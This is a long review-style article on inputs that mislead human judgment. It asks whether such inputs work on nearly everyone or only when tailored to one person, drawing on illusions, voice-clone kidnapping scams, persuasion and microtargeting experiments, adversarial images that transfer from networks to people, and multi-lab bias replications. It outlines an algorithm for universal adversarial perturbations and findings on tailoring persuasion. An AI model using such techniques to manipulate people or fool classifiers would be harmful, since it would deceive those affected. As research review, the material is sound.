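# Universal and personalized exploits of human judgment

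## What it means for an exploit of human judgment to be universal or personal

An exploit of human judgment is an input that reliably moves a person's judgment away from what that person would conclude with full information and time. The input may be a picture, a sentence, an advertisement, a phone call or an answer from a chatbot. Universal exploits work on nearly everyone, while personal exploits work only on the person they were tailored to. Psychologists, political scientists, marketing researchers and computer scientists have each collected part of the evidence on how human error divides between the two, mostly for other purposes. The answer also matters to AI developers, because they train and evaluate their systems on the judgments of human raters, and averaging many raters' scores cancels only the errors that the raters do not share.

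The Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889, is about as close to universal as an input gets. Two lines of equal length have fins at their ends, and the line whose fins splay outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it. A person who measures the lines still sees one as longer but concludes that they are equal, so the illusion misleads only people who judge the lengths by eye.

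Researchers dispute whether even the Müller-Lyer illusion affects almost everyone. In the 1960s Segall and colleagues showed the figure to members of more than a dozen societies and reported a large effect in American students and next to none among the San of southern Africa. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly does not create the illusion. It also appears in animals, in senses other than sight and in people who were born blind and later gained vision, and the older field data conflict. In response, *Beyond Muller-Lyer* reports profound differences across several illusions, using new data from British and American city dwellers, a Namibian town and rural Namibian villages.

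Some exploits are personal, such as a fraud that the FBI described in December 2025. According to its *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims*, criminals take photos of someone from social media, alter them into fake proof of life, and text a relative to demand a ransom for a kidnapping that never happened. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a version with a cloned voice. The voice works on the girl's mother because she recognizes it, but it would be unfamiliar to a stranger who picked up the same call.

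But the script behind such calls hardly changes from one victim to the next. The caller finds a relative, fakes the distress, and demands money before anyone can check. A universal exploit is therefore one fixed input or one fixed recipe that works on most people, while a personalized exploit is an input that works on a given person because it fits that person. The kidnapping call is personalized as an input, but its recipe may well be universal, depending on what share of parents it fools.

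### Transfer, targeting and personalization

An input transfers when it works on a person or model other than the one it was made for. Targeting means choosing which of several existing messages each group or person receives, as when a party sends its crime advertisement to pensioners and its school advertisement to parents. Personalization means writing or adapting a message for one person, using data about that person. For example, a chatbot might write to a voter about her own bus route.

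Researchers do not consistently distinguish "targeting" from "personalization." *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) uses the two interchangeably for assigning people to existing interventions. "Microtargeting" can mean the same thing, but *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) uses it for tailoring messages to individuals' vulnerabilities. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the strict sense of personalization, which requires some understanding of the individual and excludes merely inserting a name into a standard text. The distinction matters in practice because targeting can at most give each person the best existing message, whereas personalization can produce a new one but needs data on every recipient.

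Most of the experiments on messages measure persuasion, which can happen without anyone being misled. They compare people who saw a message with a randomized control group, and the difference, called the treatment effect, is a shift in opinion or behavior that true information can also cause. Wang and colleagues paired strangers for 1,017 online conversations in which one tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children, and 54% of those asked gave something. The persuaders told sad stories, but they also linked to the charity's website and explained how the donation worked. Someone who gives after learning what a charity does has changed her mind for a decent reason. Measuring with a ruler can expose an optical illusion, and finding the daughter safe at school shows that the kidnapping was fake, but there is no such check for a shift in support for universal basic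 income. Opinion shifts are therefore only a proxy for error, and the direction of the bias is unclear. Relevant facts may move most people alike while lies have to be tailored to the person, in which case persuasion experiments make exploits look more universal than they are. It is as easy to imagine that exploits look less universal than they are, because facts move only the people who lacked them while flattery pleases everybody.

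### Two senses of "universal"

The word "universal" comes with baggage from computer science. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a neural network mislabels it, and ordinarily an attacker computes a new one for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that would spoil most images at once. Their definition sets two conditions on the pattern v. It must be small (its size may not exceed a limit ξ), and it must satisfy

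P over images x [ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where k(x) is the label that the network gives to image x and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. The probability runs over images. The network k stays fixed throughout, and no second network enters the definition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested other networks separately, under the name "cross-model universality", and called patterns that work across both images and networks "doubly universal".

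A 2021 survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, says that "universal" refers to different images "as opposed to models". *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses the term more broadly, describing universal perturbations as misleading multiple inputs and models.

In human judgment, the person corresponds to the network, and the question they are asked corresponds to the image. A universal perturbation in the computer scientists' sense would then be a trick that misleads *one* person on most questions, such as a tone of voice that one man always trusts. A trick that misleads many people would be one that transfers between them.

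| | Fools one network or person | Fools many networks or people |
|---|---|---|
| On one image or question | Ordinary adversarial perturbation; the cloned voice | Adversarial image that transfers; the Müller-Lyer figure |
| On most images or questions | Universal perturbation; the tone one man always trusts | Doubly universal perturbation; a turn of phrase that takes in most people on most subjects |

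A perturbation that fools one network on many images will not necessarily fool other networks. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that universal perturbations transferred to other networks less well than ordinary ones did. They also remark that no natural cutoff separates universal perturbations from the rest. The same is true of inputs that mislead people, since one that misleads 60% of them and one that misleads 99% both work on "most".

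An exploit that works on one person may also work on others, because people often judge alike even when machines judge differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 participants sorted artificial images into categories. Other participants' answers predicted a person's judgment at least 85% of the time, while four neural networks matched human judgments about as often as a coin toss would. This suggests that people share judgments, but it doesn't yet show that they share errors, since people can also agree when they are right.

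### Three parts of an effect

Suppose that an experimenter could measure how far each of several inputs moves each of many people, compared with no input at all. The effect of input j on person i then splits into three parts:

effect_ij = b_j + a_i + g_ij

The input part, b_j, is the average effect of input j over all people. The person part, a_i, is the average effect of all inputs on person i minus the average over all people and inputs, so it measures how easily person i is swayed in general. The match part, g_ij, is the remainder, which measures how well input j fits person i. These definitions make the split unique. The person parts average zero across people, and the match parts average zero for each person and for each input.

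If b_j is large for some inputs and the other terms are small, those inputs are universal exploits, and an attacker can use them without knowing who the target is. If a_i dominates, the same people are fooled whichever input is used. Personalized exploits have an advantage only when the match part, which depends on the particular pairing of person and input, is large.

Real data sometimes fit this scheme neatly. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* reports on children from urban Germany, urban Japan and rural Cameroon, who adjusted the size of a red shape inside four illusions. Two of the illusions shifted the children's settings by 24% and 27% on average, and the other two by 8% and 9%. The cultures differed less, with average shifts ranging from 14% for the Cameroonian children to 20% for the German children. The effect size (η², which runs from 0 to 1) was .49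 for the kind of illusion and .15 for culture. For the interaction between them, which is the match part at the level of cultures, it was .02, no more than chance would produce. Children within a culture may still have differed in which illusion affected them most, but this comparison could not detect that.

*When stripes in clothes deceive* found that participants in an Eastern and a Western culture saw a dress with horizontal stripes as thinner than an otherwise identical plain one, although some of them believed that such stripes make the wearer look wider. The effect was similar in size in both cultures.

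### When tailoring pays

The tailoring gain is what a persuader wins by giving each person the input that works best on that person, instead of giving everybody the input with the best average:

tailoring gain = E_i[max_j effect_ij] − max_j E_i[effect_ij]

Here E_i is the average over people and max_j picks the strongest input. Take two equally common groups of people and three messages, with effects in points on some opinion scale:

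| Message | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 5 |

The best single message is A, with an average of 6. Sending B to group 1 and C to group 2 moves both groups by 9, so the tailoring gain is 3 points. Neither group is easier to move overall, so the person parts are zero and all of the gain comes from the match part. B moves group 1 by 4 points more than B's average, and C does the same for group 2, but B and C each average 1 point less than A, which reduces the gain to 3.

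Now suppose that only two messages exist. A moves group 1 by 10 points and group 2 by 2, while B moves them by 5 and 1. The gain from tailoring is zero, because A is the better message for both groups. A chart of either message's effect by group would still look like a strong case for tailoring, but it would show mostly the person part, since group 1 is more easily moved by either message. The match part favors B for group 2 by 2 points, but A's average is 3 points higher, so A is still better for that group.

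Tailoring helps only where the ranking of the messages changes from person to person. How easily a person is swayed in general does not affect that ranking, because it raises or lowers the effect of every message equally for that person. So if an advertisement works five times better on some people than on others, that alone does not show whether the others need a different advertisement.

Shchetkina and Berman work out the size of the gain for two messages when responses follow a normal distribution. Let d be the gap between the two average responses, σ the spread of people's responses to a given message, and ρ the correlation between a person's response to one message and the same person's response to the other. The advantage of one message over the other then varies across people with standard deviation s = σ√(2(1 − ρ)), and

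gain = s·φ(d/s) − d·[1 − Φ(d/s)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With s at 4 points, two messages that are equally good on average give a gain of 1.6 points. If one message leads by 4 points on average, the gain falls to 0.3, and with a lead of 8 points almost nothing is left. A high ρ has a similar effect, because it means that the people who respond to one message are the people who respond to the other. Adding messages does not always help either: a longer list is likelier to contain one that is hard to beat for nearly anybody.

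Shchetkina and Berman also analyze two large trials of text messages that encouraged people to get a flu shot, again without misleading them. One trial tested 22 messages on almost 690,000 people at Walmart, and the other tested 19 messages on about 75,000 patients of two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. They compared five methods for matching messages to people. At Walmart, the best method raised the vaccination rate from 31.2% under the best single message to 32.4%, a relative gain of 4%, with standard errors of about half a percentage point on each rate. In the health systems, the rate rose from 31.5% to 37.3%, a relative gain of 18%. The other four methods did worse, by a wide margin in the health systems, so both gains are on the generous side.

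Most of the difference between the trials came from what the senders knew. The health systems had more data on their patients, including past flu shots. When Shchetkina and Berman used only the variables that both trials had recorded, the measurable variation between the patients fell by two thirds, almost to the Walmart level. The tailoring gain defined above is therefore the maximum possible for a persuader who knows how every message would affect every person. A real persuader can achieve only the part of that gain that their data reveal.

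Measurement noise can also make tailoring appear to help when it doesn't. If three messages each moved everybody by exactly 5 points, but each measurement was off by about 1 point, picking the highest measured effect for each person would give an apparent average of about 5.8 instead of 5. Shchetkina and Berman guarded against this by matching messages to people on 70% of the data and evaluating the matches on the other 30%.

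### Which experiments measure which part

An experiment that shows a fixed message to a random half of its participants estimates b_j for that message. To learn how much messages differ in their effects, researchers need to test many of them. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on an archive of 146 experiments by American political campaigns, with 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. Projects in which many laboratories repeat one experiment instead hold the input fixed and look for heterogeneity, meaning real variation in the effect between sites or people beyond sampling noise. The standard deviation of this variation is called tau. A small tau is good evidence that an input works alike everywhere, but a large tau is harder to interpret because researchers can't separate the person part from the match part with only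 one input.

To distinguish universal exploits from personal ones, researchers have to test several inputs on the same people, as with the children's illusions, or on the same kinds of people. Message experiments can usually compare only kinds of people, because each participant sees one message and no one knows how they would have responded to the others.

Measuring the benefit of tailoring a message requires comparing the tailored message with the best single message, which many studies don't do. An experiment by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, described in the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, included that comparison. Over 23,000 people first saw various videos about two policies or only basic information. The researchers used the results to train a model that matched videos to people, and then randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants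 to the matched video, the best single video, a video drawn at random or the control group. If they had compared the matched video only with the random one, they would have mistaken the benefit of finding a good video for a benefit of matching.

Testing personalization requires one more control, since a message tailored to one person may succeed because it is well written, not because it is tailored. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* compared three kinds of message from the language model GPT-4: one tailored to the recipient's real attributes, one tailored to false attributes, and the best untailored message. Accurate tailoring showed no advantage over the best untailored message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared customized messages with a single generic one and also found no clear benefit.

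All of these designs measure only the part of the match between message and person that depends on traits the researchers recorded, such as age, party or personality. If a message works on someone because of a fact the researchers didn't record, that effect shows up as noise. A study that sorted parents by age and party, for example, would have found no match between one mother and her own daughter's voice.

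## Adversarial images that transfer between machines and people

Researchers can search systematically for a small change to a picture that misleads a neural network, then show the altered picture to other networks and to people. Nobody can run such a search on a human brain. If a picture altered to mislead a network also sways people, it has transferred to them.

### How to compute a universal perturbation

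Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build their universal pattern v from a set of training images, starting with v at zero and taking the images one at a time:

1. Add the current v to image x. If the network already changes its label, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r that pushes the image over the boundary to another label, so that k(x + v + r) ≠ k(x).
3. Add r to v.
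4. If v now exceeds the size limit ξ, replace it with the nearest pattern inside the limit. Where the limit applies to each pixel separately, this just means trimming the pixels that exceed it.

The algorithm goes through the images several times and stops once v fools the network on the desired share of them. Trimming v can undo changes made for earlier images, so there is no guarantee in advance that a small pattern will work on most images.

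The attack worked on all six networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried. They computed one pattern for each network from 10,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. The patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Further training on perturbed images helped only a little. After VGG-F was retrained this way, a newly computed pattern still fooled it on 76% of images, down from 94%.

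These networks are long obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest, but the way the patterns transferred is still instructive. The table shows the share of images on which each pattern changed the label, for four of the six networks.

| Pattern computed on | VGG-F | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
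| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Every pattern worked best on its own network and was 18% to 55% less effective on the other three. The pattern for VGG-F was the most effective on its own network, but it did not transfer best to the others.

### Why networks share weaknesses

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer between networks to the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people hardly notice but that help predict the right label. A tiny change to the image can reverse these patterns. Networks trained on similar photographs come to rely on similar patterns, so a change that reverses one of them misleads many networks.

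The evidence comes from a training set that looks mislabeled to a human. The experimenters perturbed each image until a network classified it as a different, randomly chosen category, then labeled the image with that category. A picture of a dog with a faint pattern on it might be labeled "cat". A new network trained on these images correctly classified 63% of ordinary photographs in one standard collection and 88% in another, compared with 95% and 97% after normal training. The perturbations must therefore contain real information about the categories. In a similar test with five network designs, those that learned more from such a training set were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial images.

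Universal perturbations contain less of this shared information. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten categories. Networks that learned from ordinary perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for networks that learned from universal ones and 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell when each universal pattern was computed on more images, from 34% with 16 images to 19% with 256.

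Universal patterns are easier for people to interpret than ordinary perturbations. When magnified, they show shapes that resemble dog and cat heads, birds and the outlines of cars. They also keep some of their effect when shifted across the picture, whereas the effect of ordinary perturbations drops to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. A pattern that has to work on every picture can't exploit the details of any one of them, so it is probably closer to a crude drawing of the target.

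If the same explanation holds for people, they should share weaknesses that come from common experience, but also have individual weaknesses where their experience differs.

### What the images do to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested adversarial images on 38 people. They computed a separate perturbation for each photograph, designed to make ten networks at once mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they blurred the input to mimic how the eye loses detail away from the center of gaze. Participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, then pressed one of two buttons.

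The perturbations were visible, so they might have caused errors simply by degrading the picture. To control for this, participants also saw photographs with the perturbation turned upside down, which disturbs the picture just as much but no longer lines up with it. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the perturbation was the right way up (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*).

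In another condition, neither button was correct. The photograph might show an airplane with a perturbation toward "dog", and the participant had to choose between cat and dog. More than half the time, people chose the animal or vegetable that the perturbation was designed to suggest, so the perturbations pushed them toward a particular answer and didn't only confuse them.

Veerabadran and colleagues, mostly from Google and Google DeepMind, then removed the time limit. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed something else, such as an omelet, with one version perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". No pixel changed by more than 2 to 16 levels. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, and in all three they favored the version that the networks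 would have chosen. On average, they chose it 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance when the photograph showed the thing in question and 5 to 7 points more often when it didn't. Changing the question from "cat" to "truck" changed people's answers about the same pair, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

These effects are much smaller in people than in machines. With changes of at most 2 levels, people gave the expected answer 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to compute the perturbations gave it 85.3% of the time. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly. A slight bias in a forced choice with no right answer is weak evidence about exploits of human judgment.

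The study by Veerabadran and colleagues is much better as evidence about transfer. The researchers did not tailor the images to individual participants, and some images swayed separate groups of participants, though to varying degrees. Perturbations from two very different network designs both swayed people. The researchers conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistics of natural images, much as the shared training data explanation would predict.

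It is less clear how much the effect varies between people. Elsayed and colleagues report that most, but not all, participants were less accurate with the adversarial images. Veerabadran and colleagues give no estimate of heterogeneity, and a rough calculation from their figures shows that their data could reveal little about it. Each participant judged 96 pairs at four strengths of perturbation, or about 24 pairs at each. Chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of √(0.25/24), or about 10 percentage points. At the weakest strength, the average effect was 2 points, and the reported effect size of 0.18 implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. These numbers are equally consistent with a 2-point effect in everyone and with a 10-point effect in a fifth of people and none in the rest.

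Adversarial perturbations can affect people far more when they are computed on networks trained to resist them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) trained networks on adversarial images to make them more robust, then used those networks to compute new perturbations. These changed the images much more than the perturbations in the Google study did, but by less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. A pool of 119 participants saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest perturbations, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. When a perturbation was designed to suggest a particular animal, participants chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost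 no effect.

It is debatable whether such pictures mislead anyone, because a photograph of a dog with enough crab features added may no longer count as a photograph of a dog. The averages also don't distinguish universal effects from personal ones. A rate of 60% could mean that each picture sways three in five people, or that three in five pictures sway everyone. Gaziv and colleagues leave open which effects are common to all humans and which are idiosyncratic.

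Counting the people who show an effect can make a weak effect look universal. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people can anticipate how machines label images that look like nonsense. In one of its experiments, participants matched 48 such images to 48 labels, and about 90% of them agreed with the network at above-chance rates. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) pointed out that two matches out of 48 were enough to count as above chance, and that 45% of participants would have managed this blindfolded. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance, and none of 335 people matched it on half. Agreement also varied widely between images. In a new experiment with four labels per image, people agreed with the network 50% of the time when the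 wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels also suited the image.

### Pictures that divide their viewers

In February 2015, a badly lit photograph of a blue and black dress spread across the internet because people could not agree on the dress's colors. In *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* (Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues, 2018), 29% of 52 young observers saw the dress in the photograph as blue and black, 40% as white and gold, and 31% as some other combination. This disagreement made the photograph a novelty for vision scientists, because conventional color illusions deceive different people in the same way, as *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* notes.

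*Blue-Black or White-Gold?* sets out the leading explanation. The light reaching the eye depends on both the object and the lighting, and the visual system compensates by subtracting the color it takes the lighting to have. Someone who unconsciously assumes bluish light subtracts blue and sees a white and gold dress, while someone who assumes yellowish light subtracts yellow and sees a blue and black one. The photograph gives too few clues to identify the lighting, so each viewer relies on a habitual assumption.

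Several experiments support this account. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, scrambled the image to remove information about the lighting and found that the perceptions of the two camps (24 people each) moved closer together. Martinovic (2019), in *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street*, found that people who saw white and gold were more likely to say the light came from behind the dress. But assumptions about lighting do not explain what everyone saw. *Computational modeling of color perception with biologically plausible spiking neural networks* describes an experiment by Witzel and colleagues in which altered versions of the picture could change the colors people saw but did not predict how every observer saw the original. Other researchers have linked the difference to pupil size and to pigment in the eye.

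Researchers can now make such pictures on purpose. In *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, Wallisch and Karlovich (2019) designed images of footwear that split a large sample of observers. They could predict what a person would see based on the assumptions about fabric that person had learned from experience. This illustrates the other half of the prediction from neural networks, that people with different experience make different errors.

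Whether people see the dress's true colors depends on whether the light they assume matches the light in the scene, not on how gullible they are. The same pixels could have come from a white and gold dress in bluish light, and then the people who saw blue and black would have been wrong. An attacker who knew which light a person tends to assume could choose a scene to fool that person. Without that knowledge, the attacker would fool only some of the audience.

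### Images fitted to one observer

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, tried to make images for particular people. They generated almost 20,000 handwritten digits that lay on a network's boundary between two numbers, such as a shape between 3 and 7, and collected judgments from 246 people. Training a network on everybody's answers improved its predictions by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person, and it helped for 241 of the 246. Most of the predictable part of these judgments was therefore common to the group. The personal part may be underestimated, because the network had only a few hundred answers from each person.

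The researchers then recruited 18 people, collected 500 answers from each, and trained a personal network for each person. For every pair of participants, they generated about 180 new digits meant to look like one number to one person and a different number to the other. The pair split between the two intended numbers, with one person choosing each, 3 percentage points more often than they did on digits not made for them. When they split, the share of cases in which each person saw the number intended for them rose by 12 points. Personalization therefore had a modest effect, on shapes so ambiguous that neither answer was wrong. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the approach to facial expressions, with 66 participants, and proposes that people draw the boundaries between expressions in different places.

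These modest gains may reflect the method more than human vision. Wei and colleagues had to approximate each person with a network trained on a few hundred button presses, whereas someone attacking a network can query it thousands of times and use its exact responses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* shows how much that access matters. Each of the four networks it tested agreed with people no more often than chance on images designed to expose its own weaknesses, but 65% to 72% of the time on images designed to expose those of other networks. Much of each network's weakness was specific to it, and only a search aimed at that network revealed it.

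People may each have weaknesses of the same kind that others don't share, as the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015, and these could stay hidden because targeting an individual observer directly is so hard. The close agreement between participants in the 2026 experiment does not rule this out, because the search optimized those images to make networks disagree, not people.

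## Judgment biases tested across many laboratories and countries

Many classic experiments on human judgment use inputs that a manipulator could also use, such as an irrelevant number before an estimate or a description that makes a saving look bigger. Most of the original studies took place in a single Western country, often with fewer than 200 participants. Since 2014, networks of laboratories have repeated these experiments with identical materials at dozens of sites. The replications show whether an input that misleads people in one place also misleads people elsewhere.

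### How to tell real differences from noise

Each site randomly assigns its participants to the same two conditions and reports an effect, usually as Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. The results always differ from site to site, if only because each site tests a limited number of people. A random-effects meta-analysis therefore splits the effect y at site k into three terms:

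y_k = μ + u_k + e_k

Here μ is the average effect over all sites, u_k is the real deviation of site k, and e_k is sampling noise. Tau is the standard deviation of the u_k. The number of people at a site determines how large the noise should be, so the analysis can estimate tau from the variation that noise does not explain. The usual significance test computes Q, the sum of the sites' squared deviations from the average, each divided by its expected noise variance. If the sites do not really differ, Q is about the number of sites minus one.

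Researchers often report heterogeneity as I-squared, the share of the observed variation that is real:

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the typical noise variance at one site. By convention, 25% counts as small, 50% as medium and 75% as large. The weakness of I-squared is that larger samples shrink σ² and so push the figure up, even though the sites differ no more than before. As Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, point out, tripling every sample turns an I-squared of 25% into 50%, and samples nine times as large turn it into 75%. Tau does not have this defect, but it can only be compared between effects measured in the same units.

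### Twenty-eight findings at 125 sites

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each sample completed one of two sets of tasks, one testing 13 of the findings and the other 15. The tasks were in random order and took about half an hour in total. Reviewers approved the protocols before data collection, and laboratories translated the materials and converted sums of money into local currency.

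Fifteen of the 28 findings replicated at the usual threshold of p < .05, and 14 at the much stricter p < .0001. The median effect size fell from d = 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Where the overall effect was near zero, typically more than 90% of the samples showed no significant effect. This is evidence against a common explanation for failed replications, that the effect exists only in some places, because such an effect would have appeared strongly at some sites.

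Because every participant completed many tasks, Klein and colleagues could also compare how much effect sizes varied between findings and between samples. Differences between findings accounted for 78% of the variation, and general differences between samples for 0.4%. At the level of sites, then, the input part of an effect was large and the person part was close to zero, and no university's participants were generally easier to sway. The remaining fifth or so of the variation combines sampling noise with differences specific to particular pairings of site and finding.

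Klein and colleagues report a tau near zero for 19 findings, near .10 for eight, and .24 for one. These figures understate the differences between sites for two reasons. First, they are on the scale of correlations, where .10 corresponds to at least 0.2 in units of d. Second, some of the taus listed as zero are actually higher. One finding has a listed tau of .00 and an I-squared of 65%, which cannot both be exact. Klein and colleagues probably rounded the variances before taking their square roots. When Olsson-Collentine and colleagues recalculated the taus, six of the 19 values near zero were between .05 and .07.

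To compare cultures, Klein and colleagues scored each country on whether it is Western and on its economic development, education, industry and democracy, then split the samples into two groups at the average score. Of the 14 findings that clearly replicated, 13 were similarly strong in both groups. Only three of the 28 findings differed significantly between the groups.

In the finding with the largest tau, the same input had opposite effects on different people. Participants saw a map of an invented city and marked where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans placed the rich person farther north (d = 1.03), while participants in Hong Kong placed the rich person farther south (d = −0.55), where wealthy people live in their own city. Among participants anywhere who said wealthy people in their hometown lived in the north, the effect was 0.99. People were relying on local experience,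 much as viewers of the blue and black dress relied on the light they were used to. A swindler selling property in an unfamiliar city could exploit that habit, but would have to know where the buyer grew up.

### The biases one by one

In the test of correspondence bias, participants read a student's essay for or against the death penalty and learned that the student had been told which side to argue. They still took the essay as a sign of the writer's own view. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favor), they rated that view 11.0 after an essay in favor and 4.5 after an essay against. The effect was significant in every sample. The original study found the effect much weaker in Japanese students than in American ones, but in the replication it was about equally strong in the more and the less Western samples, with effect sizes of 1.81 and 1.84.

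In a test of the less-is-better effect, participants imagined that a friend had given them either an expensive scarf or a coat that was cheap for a coat but cost slightly more than the scarf. Those who imagined the scarf rated their friend as more generous, at 5.5 versus 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The effect was significant in 89% of the samples.

Klein and colleagues tested framing with a shopping problem. Participants were buying a cheap item and a costly one, and could save a fixed sum by going to another branch of the shop 20 minutes away. When the discount was on the cheap item, 49% said they would go, compared with 32% when it was on the costly one. The effect varied little between sites beyond sampling noise, but it was statistically significant in only 45% of the samples. Samples of about 120 people were often too small to detect it, so a reader who simply counted successes and failures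 would have concluded that the effect depends on the place.

Two other effects were weak or absent. Participants who imagined going to class unprepared thought the professor was more likely to call on them than those who imagined going prepared, with ratings of 4.6 and 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Changing the number in a phone's name did not influence sales forecasts. Participants expected the P97 to make 49.9% of its sales in their own region and the P17 to make 49.0%.

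Yet numbers can influence people very strongly when they have to think about them. An earlier project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. In its anchoring tasks, participants received a figure that was far too high or far too low before estimating a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest. The four anchoring effect sizes ranged from 1.2 to 2.5. These tasks are the closest to exploits in the strict sense, because the questions have correct answers.

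The same project tested three other well-known biases. In gain-loss framing, people choose differently between a safe and a risky option when the outcomes are described as lives saved instead of lives lost. In the sunk-cost task, people were keener to attend a hypothetical game in bad weather if they had paid for the ticket. In the gambler's fallacy task, a rare run of dice rolls made people think the player had been rolling for longer.

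The table lists these effects by strength. The taus for the findings from Klein and colleagues are rough conversions from the correlation scale into units of d, made by multiplying each tau by 2/(1 − r²)^1.5, where r is the correlation. The other taus come directly from the recalculation by Olsson-Collentine and colleagues.

| Bias | Average effect (d) | Tau (in units of d) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: babies born per day | 2.53 | 0.30 |
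| Anchoring: height of Everest | 2.41 | 0.69 |
| Anchoring: population of Chicago | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| Correspondence bias | 1.82 | 0.34 |
| Anchoring: distance to New York | 1.21 | 0.15 |
| Less-is-better effect | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Gain-loss framing | 0.66 | below 0.01 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Framing of a discount | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Sunk costs | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Tempting fate | 0.18 | 0.13 |
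| Number in a product name | 0.04 | 0.11 |

All four anchoring questions use the same procedure, but their taus range from 0.15 to 0.69. A likely reason is that people who already know an answer, such as the height of Everest, don't need an anchor, and the share of such people probably differs between sites. With the largest tau, 0.69 around an average effect of 2.41, about 95% of sites should still have a true effect between 1.1 and 3.8, and even 1.1 is large by the standards of psychology.

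### Stronger effects vary more

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues collected 68 meta-analyses from 13 multi-laboratory projects, including the two above. In 48 of them (71%), the test for heterogeneity was not significant. Simulations showed that the tests would have detected medium heterogeneity 90% of the time on average, but small heterogeneity, defined as an I-squared of 25%, only 43% of the time. Large differences between sites are therefore rare in these data, while small ones could easily have gone unnoticed. Estimates of heterogeneity were above zero in 76% of the meta-analyses, compared with about 47% expected if no sites differed, which suggests that the tests did miss some small differences.

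Larger effects tended to vary more. Among the 43 effects that could be expressed in units of d, the correlation between effect size and tau was .77, or .74 without the anchoring tasks. The 22 effects whose average was indistinguishable from zero had an average tau of 0.018.

Part of this pattern may come from measurement error. If the true correlation between two things is .50 everywhere, but imprecise questionnaires reduce the measured correlation to 60%, 70% and 80% of that at three different sites, the sites will report .30, .35 and .40. If the true correlation is zero, all three will report zero. But people at different sites may also really differ in how strongly they respond, and those differences would be largest for the strongest inputs too.

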